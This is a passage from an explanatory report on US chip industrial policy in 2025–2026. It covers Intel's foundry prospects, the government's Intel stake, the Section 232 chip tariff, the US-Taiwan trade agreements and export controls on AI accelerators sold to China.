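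Once the layout is finished, the chip has to be qualified. The customer pays for masks, waits about three months for the first wafers and tests the chips. A standard reliability test runs them at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If a serious fault appears, the customer has to repeat much of this work. Moving a large accelerator would probably take two years or more, including the redesign, which is about as long as Nvidia takes between generations. A company would therefore usually choose Intel for a future chip rather than move a current one.

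Poor yields can cancel out the savings from a cheaper wafer. If TSMC charges $20,000 for a wafer with 30 good accelerator dies, each good die costs about $667. If an Intel wafer had only 15 good dies, Intel would have to charge less than $10,000 for it to beat that price. Intel could promise to charge only for working dies, but if yields were bad, the customer would still have too few chips to sell.

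Intel also competes with the companies it wants as customers. AMD sells server processors that compete with Intel's Xeon line, and Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own. Intel is also developing data center GPUs. Customers have to trust that Intel's product teams will not see their designs and that Intel will not put its own chips first in a shortage. Intel has separated the foundry's accounts and customer data from its product business, but favoritism in a shortage is harder to rule out. In October, Tan's immediate priority was to make more Xeons. TSMC has no chips of its own to favor, although it still has to choose among its customers.

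Some designers may accept these problems because TSMC cannot supply all the wafers they want. They could start with a smaller or less important chip, such as a networking chip or a low-end processor, and keep their main accelerator at TSMC. This would give Intel experience with outside customers, but it would do little at first to protect the supply of AI chips.

### Samsung in Taylor and Musk's Terafab

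Samsung's fab in Taylor missed its 2024 start partly because Samsung had too few customers and slowed the installation of machines. Samsung also switched its plans from 4-nanometer to 2-nanometer chips. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung through 2033, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the Taylor fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip for cars and robots. Samsung then aimed to start production in 2026.

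Tesla's contract is worth about $2 billion a year, though Musk said that Tesla would probably buy several times as much. A fab that made 20,000 wafers a month and sold them for $20,000 each would bring in $4.8 billion a year, so the contract alone would fill less than half of it. Samsung also has to win back chip designers who left because of poor yields, including Nvidia, which used Samsung for its 2020 gaming GPUs and then moved to TSMC. Samsung has the advantage of making both high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, though it makes the memory in South Korea.

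Terafab is far less certain. Musk said in November 2025 that Tesla might have to build a "gigantic" fab because its suppliers could not make enough chips, and suggested a starting capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, now leads the project. It planned to spend $55 billion at first, enough for about two and a half fabs at TSMC's average cost in Arizona. Musk also wants Terafab to make memory chips and do packaging, which would leave less money for logic chips.

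None of Musk's companies has run a leading-edge fab or developed a process for one. Intel joined his Terafab project in April 2026, and Musk said he planned to use Intel's 14A process. Terafab could add a lot of American production, but it would still depend on Intel's knowledge, or on TSMC's if TSMC ran part of it. If it used 14A, it would probably start after Intel's own fabs, which are due to reach high volume in 2028.

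### The case for and against state ownership

Supporters of the government's stake argue that chipmaking needs a patient investor because a new process takes years to develop and may lose money for several more. Other shareholders can lose patience in an afternoon, as they did on October 30. But the government provided money only once, and its $8.9 billion would cover less than half of Intel's capital spending in 2026. Intel later raised far more from ordinary investors. The stake may matter more as a signal that the government will not let Intel fail, which makes it safer for customers to commit to a chip that Intel will make for five years or more.

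A second argument is that the United States needs a manufacturer with its research, managers and fabs in the country. TSMC's Arizona fabs rely on processes developed in Taiwan. Intel develops 18A and 14A mainly in Oregon, so a war over Taiwan would not stop that work. The warrant helps keep Intel's fabs under the same control as its research by making it costly for Intel to sell control of them. But discouraging a sale could do harm if a better-run owner wanted to buy the fabs, or if outside designers would trust a foundry more once it was independent of Intel's product business.

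The government did not need shares to support Intel. The original grant paid for particular factories and let the government reclaim its money if Intel failed to build them. As a shareholder, it can profit from Intel's server processors even if the Ohio factories never open.

Opponents also worry that officials will press companies to buy from Intel. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including in its dealings with customers. A designer that needs an export license or tariff relief may find it hard to refuse a suggestion from the department that owns Intel shares. Such orders would fill Intel's fabs and might improve its yields. But they would hide whether Intel was competitive, and the designers would suffer if the chips were late or faulty.

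The government also regulates Intel and its rivals. It sets subsidies for TSMC and Samsung and tariffs on imported chips, decides which accelerators can be exported to China, and may one day write AI rules that depend on chips. Each of these decisions can now change the value of the government's stake in Intel. The stake may also change how foreign governments treat Intel. The company warned investors in August 2025 that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76 percent of its revenue.

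Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, alleges that Intel's board "caved to the government's extortion." Intel's lawyers respond that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the deal, according to TechSpot. A federal judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

Intel insists that its turnaround is independently run (Yu, 2026, *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run*). The voting terms of the US stake support this, since they give the government less formal influence than an ordinary 10 percent shareholder would have. But they do not limit its power over grants, tariffs and export licenses. The government owned no Intel shares when Trump pressed Tan to resign and obtained a tenth of the company. Officials already had that power, and the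 stake gives them a financial reason to use it for Intel's benefit.

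## The 2026 chip tariff and the agreement between the US and Taiwan

Intel and Samsung both slowed work on American fabs because they had too few customers. Subsidies make such fabs cheaper to build but do not bring them orders. A tariff could bring them orders by making imported chips more expensive than American ones. President Trump imposed a chip tariff in January 2026, but it exempts nearly all the accelerators that American data centers import. He has used the threat of a broader tariff to get promises of investment from Taiwan.

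### What the tariff covers

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates them. Commerce began investigating chips in April 2025. That August, Trump said he would set a tariff of about 100 percent and exempt companies that were building in the United States.

Commerce finished its report in December. According to Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Commerce found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Commerce recommended a 25 percent tariff on a very narrow group of chips while trade negotiations continued, followed by a broader tariff with relief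 for companies that invest in American production.

The narrow tariff took effect on January 15, 2026. It applies to three customs categories for computers and their parts, and only to products with a logic chip in one of two performance ranges. The first measure of performance is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200, for example, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The second measure is how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory.

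| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In a taxed range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First taxed range** | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | |
| **Second taxed range** | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
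| Nvidia Rubin | Over 100,000 | Over 16,000 | No |

The ranges fit the H200 and the MI325X, the two models named in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. Both are older than the chips American developers now buy in quantity. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, helps explain the choice by describing the target as products not intended for use in the United States. In practice, that mainly means H200s that pass through the country on their way to China. Importers can normally reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation does not allow this for the chip tariff.

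### The exceptions

Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if it is imported for one of seven uses in the United States: data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civilian industry or the public sector. The Commerce Department can add other uses.

A data center qualifies for the tariff exemption only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough for roughly 70,000 H200s. The exemption for startups covers "emerging growth companies," which under securities law generally means companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. A large bank that bought 1,000 H200s for its own small data center might therefore have to pay the tariff, unless it used them for research.

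In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a customs category that includes servers, and importers paid the tariff on hardly any of them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent duty on the full amount would have been $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion a year at that pace.

Hsiao credits the data center exception for this. The performance ranges probably matter more, because servers with Blackwell or Rubin GPUs would owe no tariff even without the exception. If Trump removed only the exception, most new AI servers would still enter tariff-free. To collect anything close to $35.8 billion, he would also have to widen the ranges.

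### The agreement of January 15

On the day the tariff took effect, the United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment deal through the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies, since they have no diplomatic relations. The governments did not release the full text at the time, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted, but the Commerce Department published the main terms.

Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest more. In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 percent to 15 percent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also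 promised Taiwanese chipmakers favorable treatment under any later chip tariff.

The two sums add up to the $500 billion in the headline of NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026), but a guarantee is very different from an investment because Taiwan would pay only if borrowers failed to repay their loans. If it guaranteed $250 billion of loans and lost 5 percent of that amount, the cost would be $12.5 billion.

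Some of the promised investment was also not new. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January that the $250 billion included the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in 2025. If TSMC's further $100 billion from July also counts, the company accounts for four-fifths of the total. In September, Taiwanese companies planned to add another $20 billion, mostly from chip companies, their suppliers and makers of AI servers, according to *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (Taipei Times, 2026).

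### How the quotas would work

A Taiwanese company that is building a fab in the United States may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a fab for 100,000 wafers a year could therefore import 250,000 wafers a year without these duties during construction and 150,000 a year afterward.

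| Wafers a year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff-free imports | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Made in the new US fab | 0 | 100,000 |
| **Total supply without tariff** | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total stays the same because the fab's output replaces the imports that lose their exemption. A company that sells 250,000 wafers a year in the United States can avoid the tariff permanently only by making 40 percent of them there.

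If the company sold 300,000 wafers a year, it would owe duty on 50,000 in either period. At $20,000 a wafer and an illustrative rate of 15 percent, the duty would be $150 million a year. The Commerce Department has promised a lower rate for imports above the quota during construction, but it has not published that rate or promised a lower one for after construction ends.

TSMC would probably never reach its quota. Suppose each of its Arizona fabs can make 240,000 wafers a year, the rate it planned in 2020, and Commerce counts the fabs it started before the agreement. The four unfinished fabs would earn a quota of 2.4 million wafers, and the finished one would earn 360,000. The total is about a third of Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic, as the OECD counts it. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older kinds of chips and owns no American fab, might get no quota at all.

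The two governments would also have to decide how to count chips that arrive inside phones, cars and servers. Nvidia has no fabs, so it would need a share of TSMC's quota. The stage at which customs officers apply the duty matters even more. A $20,000 wafer with 30 good dies is enough for 15 accelerators, which would sell for $600,000 at $40,000 each. A 25 percent duty would be $5,000 on the wafer but $150,000 on the accelerators.

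### How much of Taiwan's production should move

American officials have asked for much more than the agreement requires. In September 2025, Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief negotiator, replied that the two sides had never discussed such a split and that Taiwan would not accept it.

After the January agreement, Lutnick said the goal was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that companies that refused to build there would probably face a 100 percent tariff. He also expected TSMC to double its American presence, NTD reported. In February, Cheng called moving 40 percent "impossible" because Taiwan had built its network of chipmakers and suppliers over decades.

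Taiwan's economy ministry expects a much slower shift. In January it estimated that Taiwan would have 85 percent of the two countries' combined capacity at 5 nanometers and below in 2030, and 80 percent in 2036.

Part of this dispute is about whether to move factories or add new ones. The OECD lists American capacity for advanced logic, planned or under construction, equal to 40 percent of what Taiwan has today. If companies build all of it, Lutnick could claim to have met his target. But Taiwan would have kept all its fabs and added capacity of its own, although its silicon shield might be weaker. Much of the American increase would come from companies other than TSMC.

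### From the February agreement to November

The two sides expanded the tariff terms into an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied natural gas and crude oil from 2025 through 2029, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The American gas could make Taiwan less reliant on Qatari gas.

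Days later, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs, the general duties that the agreement had lowered to 15 percent. Trump had imposed them under an emergency powers law. The chip tariff remained in effect because its legal basis is Section 232.

The administration has been rebuilding the general tariffs under other laws. A temporary 10 percent duty was due to expire on July 24, according to *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (Shu, 2026). On the same day, the US Trade Representative was to begin charging a 10 percent duty related to forced labor on certain Taiwanese goods, according to *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). That duty falls under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices.

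In November, USTR proposed a 15 percent tariff on Taiwan after a second Section 301 investigation, which covered excess manufacturing capacity. The tariff would not be added to the forced-labor duty, and Cheng expects a final decision in January 2027, according to 洪's *美擬對台課15％產能過剩關稅 鄭麗君：有信心續享2232項產品豁免* (2026). USTR plans to exempt chips, computers and servers but has kept open an alternative of up to 25 percent, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. If USTR adopts the main proposal, Taiwan will face roughly the general tariff it negotiated in February.

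Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties have a majority, also has to review the February agreement and appears not to have approved it yet. In July, the planned tariff changes for American cars were still held up in legislative review, Shu reported. According to 應 (2026), in *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明*, the ruling party was relying on the signed agreement in November, while opposition parties urged the government to prepare for higher tariffs.

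### The broader tariff that has not arrived

In his proclamation, Trump told the Commerce Department to update him by July 1 on the market for data center chips so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) says the department had not published a report by August 27. The proclamation does not require publication, so Trump may have received the update privately. Companies planning data centers cannot tell whether their exception from the tariff will last.

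That week, the administration was considering duties that would extend to consumer electronics and servers, according to *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026). On September 2, Lutnick confirmed that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

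Taiwan has been trying to delay a broad US chip tariff. In June, Cheng asked the United States to settle the quotas and a list of exempt products before imposing one, and said "the later the better" until then, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). The quotas have little value today because most chips face no Section 232 duty, but they would become valuable as soon as a broad tariff began.

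By early December 2026, the administration had still not imposed one. After the TSMC groundbreaking on December 4, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). USTR has also proposed duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean goods, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the memory market. But those duties would not apply to memory chips, because USTR excluded products that fall under Section 232 (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

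### The polysilicon tariff

On August 6, Trump ordered minimum import prices and a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon used in chips and solar panels, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces tariffs, minimum prices on polysilicon imports* (2026). According to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026), the tariff applies to polysilicon and related products from every country and was due to take effect on December 4, with exemptions for chip-related companies that invest in the United States.

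A tariff on silicon should hardly affect the cost of chips. A blank 300-millimeter wafer costs roughly $100 to $150, so even a 15 percent duty on its full price would add at most about $23 to a finished wafer worth about $20,000. Solar panels are more exposed because silicon makes up much more of their cost.

### Estimates of what a broader tariff would cost

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated in June 2026 that applying the 25 percent rate to data centers would cost about $90 billion a year and lead to the loss of 243,000 jobs. The group also estimated that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere about $450 billion of planned capacity, Stan reported.

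CCIA's members would pay much of this tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on how many projects companies would cancel. The duty itself, about $72 billion a year at the early 2026 import rate, would go to the US Treasury, so it is not a loss to the whole economy. The $450 billion includes both canceled and delayed data centers, although one that opens a year late costs the economy much less than one that is never built.

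In 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies, modeled a wider tariff of 25 percent on all imported chips. In its model, higher prices lead businesses to buy less computing equipment, which slows productivity growth. US output would be 0.18 percent lower in the first year and 0.76 percent lower by the tenth, for a total loss of about $1.4 trillion over the decade.

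The two results are hard to compare because CCIA looked at data centers, while ITIF looked at every industry that uses chips. ITIF's model also assumes that the tariff applies to everyone, but Lutnick plans to exempt companies that build in America. If TSMC, Samsung and Micron all qualified, the cost would be far lower, but their customers would also be under far less pressure to buy American chips.

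Neither figure is enough to determine whether a tariff would be worthwhile as insurance against losing Taiwan's fabs. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would cost the United States 3.2 percent of GDP and a war 6.6 percent. If the tariff eventually cost 0.76 percent of GDP a year and moved enough production to prevent the whole loss, the annual chance of a blockade would have to be at least 24 percent, or that of a war at least 12 percent, for the tariff to pay for itself. Few forecasters put the risk that high. A tariff with many exemptions would cost less, but it would probably also move less production.

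### The case for tariffs

A 25 percent tariff would make Arizona chips cheaper for AMD than chips imported from Taiwan, since AMD expected to pay 5 to 20 percent more for chips from Arizona. A chip that costs $100 in Taiwan would cost $125 after the tariff, while the Arizona version would cost $105 to $120. The government would collect revenue from the tariff instead of paying a subsidy.

A tariff can move chip orders to the US only if an American fab has room for them. Customers have booked TSMC's Arizona capacity through the end of 2027, so until more fabs open, a tariff would mostly make them pay more for the same Taiwanese chips. The tariff could help Intel and Samsung sooner, since both need customers for their new manufacturing processes. But a designer would need a year or more to move a chip to either company, and would have to expect the tariff to last longer than that.

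Tariffs can also work as a threat. Taiwan agreed to the January terms while Commerce was preparing a broad tariff, and companies have announced large investments since. It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed, because AI companies were already ordering more chips than TSMC could make.

### The case against

A tariff on servers would make data centers much more expensive. At 25 percent, it could add up to $10 billion to the roughly $40 billion that Nvidia can charge per gigawatt for its Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia has high enough margins to absorb some of that, but little reason to do so while buyers in other countries want everything it can make. Developers could avoid the tariff by building in Canada, for example, and serving American users from there. The United States would then have fewer data centers, and the chips would still come from Taiwan.

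Fabs would also become more expensive if the broader tariff covered chipmaking machines, which Commerce investigated too. If a $20 billion fab used $9 billion of imported machines, a 25 percent duty would add $2.25 billion to its cost and offset 40 percent of its $5.6 billion tax credit. TSMC warned Commerce in 2025 that new import restrictions could create uncertainty for its Arizona project.

A broad tariff could apply even to accelerator dies made in Arizona, because they are packaged in Taiwan and return as imports. Unless customs rules exempted the American part of their value, designers would have less reason to use the Arizona fab.

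Critics with very different politics agree that a broad tariff would do harm. *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security* (Mihalick, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues for targeted measures instead. In *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), Chinese analysts interviewed by the state-run Global Times expect tariffs to raise costs and distort investment without reshaping the industry. China has an obvious interest in discouraging the policy, but that does not invalidate the objection about cost.

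American export controls have also prevented the kind of investment that the tariffs were supposed to attract. Solidigm, an SK Hynix subsidiary that makes flash memory for storage, planned to invest about $45 billion in two plants in Marcy, New York. SK Hynix expected sales from its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but it could not get American approval to send more equipment there. Solidigm has now dropped the New York plants, Lee reported.

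## Export controls: how the US uses other countries' dependence

American chip designers depend on TSMC's fabs, which in turn depend on American machines and software. Since 2020 the US government has used the fabs' dependence to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. US export rules apply to American chipmaking machines wherever they are sent, and to many foreign goods made with them. The rules therefore limit what TSMC may make in Taiwan for Chinese customers, and they are why SK Hynix needed American approval to equip its own factory in China.

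### How Washington can block a sale in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an accelerator and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. No American company is party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States, but TSMC still has to answer three questions to determine whether the rule applies.

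1. Is the chip powerful enough? The version of the rule for advanced computing covers chips above certain performance limits, and computers that contain them.
2. Did US technology produce it? It is enough that one "major component" of the fab is itself the product of listed US technology or software. That means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.
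3. Who will receive it, and where? TSMC needs a license to send the chip to China, or to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if that company takes delivery elsewhere.

BIS presumes denial of such licenses, so it would almost certainly refuse. Until 2025, whether US law applied to the chip also depended on its destination. The rule now covers powerful chips sent anywhere, and the latest revision kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

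Every advanced fab meets the test for US technology because it uses machines from three California companies. Applied Materials' machines deposit thin layers of material, Lam Research's etch them, and KLA's look for defects. Most chip designers also use software from Synopsys or Cadence. If TSMC ignored the rule, the United States could fine it or stop American companies from selling it parts and software.

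A stricter version applies to certain companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. It covers any item, however simple, made with the listed technology if the seller knows one of these companies is involved. BIS created this version for Huawei in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to Chinese organizations it linked to advanced computing, according to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, from an export compliance training site. In September 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14 percent of its revenue the year before.

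### Where the US needs its allies

China can also make its own accelerators, so the United States has tried to limit the machines that SMIC, China's leading foundry, can buy. This requires help from the Netherlands and Japan. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has not licensed one. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Dutch also began to require licenses for ASML's better immersion machines, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

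In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines but exempted some countries, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. The extension gave BIS a way to act without other governments' agreement. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls, while Taiwan and South Korea were not. BIS could withdraw the exemptions, which gives it leverage over the exempt countries.

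The allies have a lot of money at stake. In 2024, China accounted for 44 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to a congressional report cited in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Chinese chipmakers were probably buying extra machines before the rules tightened, so those shares may not last. The report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, recommends applying the rule to allied companies if their governments do not match American controls.

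A bill called the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to do so. It covers immersion machines and support for equipment already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The support provision may matter most, because it would affect machines that Chinese fabs already own. The Dutch government considers the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

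For export controls, the US needs Taiwan mainly for enforcement. American officials cannot search an office in Hsinchu or question its staff without Taiwanese help. In 2025, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list, which made unlicensed sales to them illegal under Taiwanese law too.

### The chip rules since 2022

| Date | Main change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for fast AI chips and for tools to make advanced chips | In force, with revisions |
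| October 2023 | New performance limits; more countries | In force, with revisions |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools | In force |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule for the whole world | Never enforced; mostly removed in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | Checks by foundries on their customers | In force; stricter since November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
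| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies; five more countries | In force since November 19 |

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but did arithmetic as fast as the originals. A year later, BIS dropped the data exchange limit and added a limit on performance per square millimeter, to keep buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the changes as closing loopholes.

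Nvidia then designed the H20, which can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The limits didn't cover memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running finished models.

The December 2024 rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. Without foreign HBM, Huawei would need a Chinese supplier, even if SMIC could make all the logic dies Huawei wanted. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List the same day, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

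The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was far more ambitious. It let 18 close allies, including Taiwan, buy accelerators with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits, with a basic national allowance through 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models.

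The rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia and several governments objected that buyers would turn to Huawei. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

For the next 18 months, companies were unsure which parts still applied. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that Chinese companies' foreign branches still needed licenses because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

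### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

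Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of the dies, and SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so Huawei could make 1 million to 1.45 million accelerators if every die worked and it had enough memory. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, so one customer's orders at TSMC could have given Huawei the equivalent of at least five years' production at that rate.

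The case exposed a weakness in the foreign direct product rule. TSMC used US technology, but to comply with the rule it also had to know who would get the chips, and chip designers have reasons to keep their customers' names secret. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted data center chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's Rubin has more than 300 billion. The packaging company does this check because a foundry cannot tell from the wafer alone how many dies the final product will contain. Morrison Foerster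 notes that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers without BIS approval, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

This puts more of the work on TSMC, which already sees each design's layout and transistor count. It also requires Chinese companies that design chips for phones or cars to show that their products are harmless before TSMC will make them. Some of their orders will probably go to SMIC instead.

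### Paying for permission to sell the H20

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after Jensen Huang met President Trump, the administration agreed to grant licenses. Trump said in August that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15 percent. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

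The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors that the government expected at least 15 percent but had not published a regulation to collect it.

China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

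### How the 25 percent tariff works for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. The H200's total processing performance is almost seven times the H20's. This time the administration collected the money through a tariff instead of a share of revenue.

TSMC makes and packages the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia's shipments to China would not normally pass through the United States. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule of January 15, limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States. An independent American laboratory must first test a sample of the chips in the United States. Shipments from anywhere else, including Taiwan, still face a presumption of denial.

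Nvidia therefore has to import the chips before it can export them, and the tariff that took effect on the same day charges 25 percent when they arrive. The Constitution lets the government tax imports but not exports. A court might still treat the tariff as an export tax, because chips that stay in an American data center are exempt. But Nvidia had little reason to sue, since the payment came with permission to sell the chips.

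The licenses also require that a chip model's sales in China not exceed half of its sales in the US or delay orders from American customers. The exporter has to certify that making the chips will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

### What Nvidia has sold

Very few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that exports had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the US government does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

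In August, China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Their US licenses were understood to cover up to 100,000 chips each, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, and its forecast includes no such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If customs had valued the chips at their full sale price, the tariff would have raised $600 million.

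If each H200 cost $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them. Nvidia ships Rubin GPUs with the same total processing performance in less than six days, mostly to other countries. The sales were too small to change China's position much and too brief to show whether regular supplies would have reduced demand for Huawei's chips.

### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy certain chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

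The new rule requires a license to supply accelerators to any data center that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s, or two Vera Rubin racks. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future shipments.

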